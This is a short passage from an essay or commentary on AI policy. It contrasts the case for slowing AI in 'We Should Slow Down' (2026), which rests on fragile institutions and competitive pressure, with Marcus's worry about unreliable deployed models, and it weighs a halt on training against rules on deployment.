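*We Should Slow Down* (2026) gives a different reason. Its author regrets missing the chance to sign July's letter on pacing, and fears that enormous technological progress in a very short time will strain social institutions that are already fragile. The author also worries that competition and the need to justify high valuations will make the leading companies rush. Both concerns apply even if alignment turns out to be easy.

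Both positions recognise losses from AI other than extinction, so someone can consistently hold either one while putting the probability of extinction near zero. Their holders still have to say how much to slow down, and their reasons support different policies. A halt on training larger models would give society time to adapt to them, which is the essay's goal, but it would do little about the unreliable models already in use, which worried Marcus. His concern is a better reason for rules about where companies may deploy AI, and someone could support strict deployment rules without wanting to slow research.
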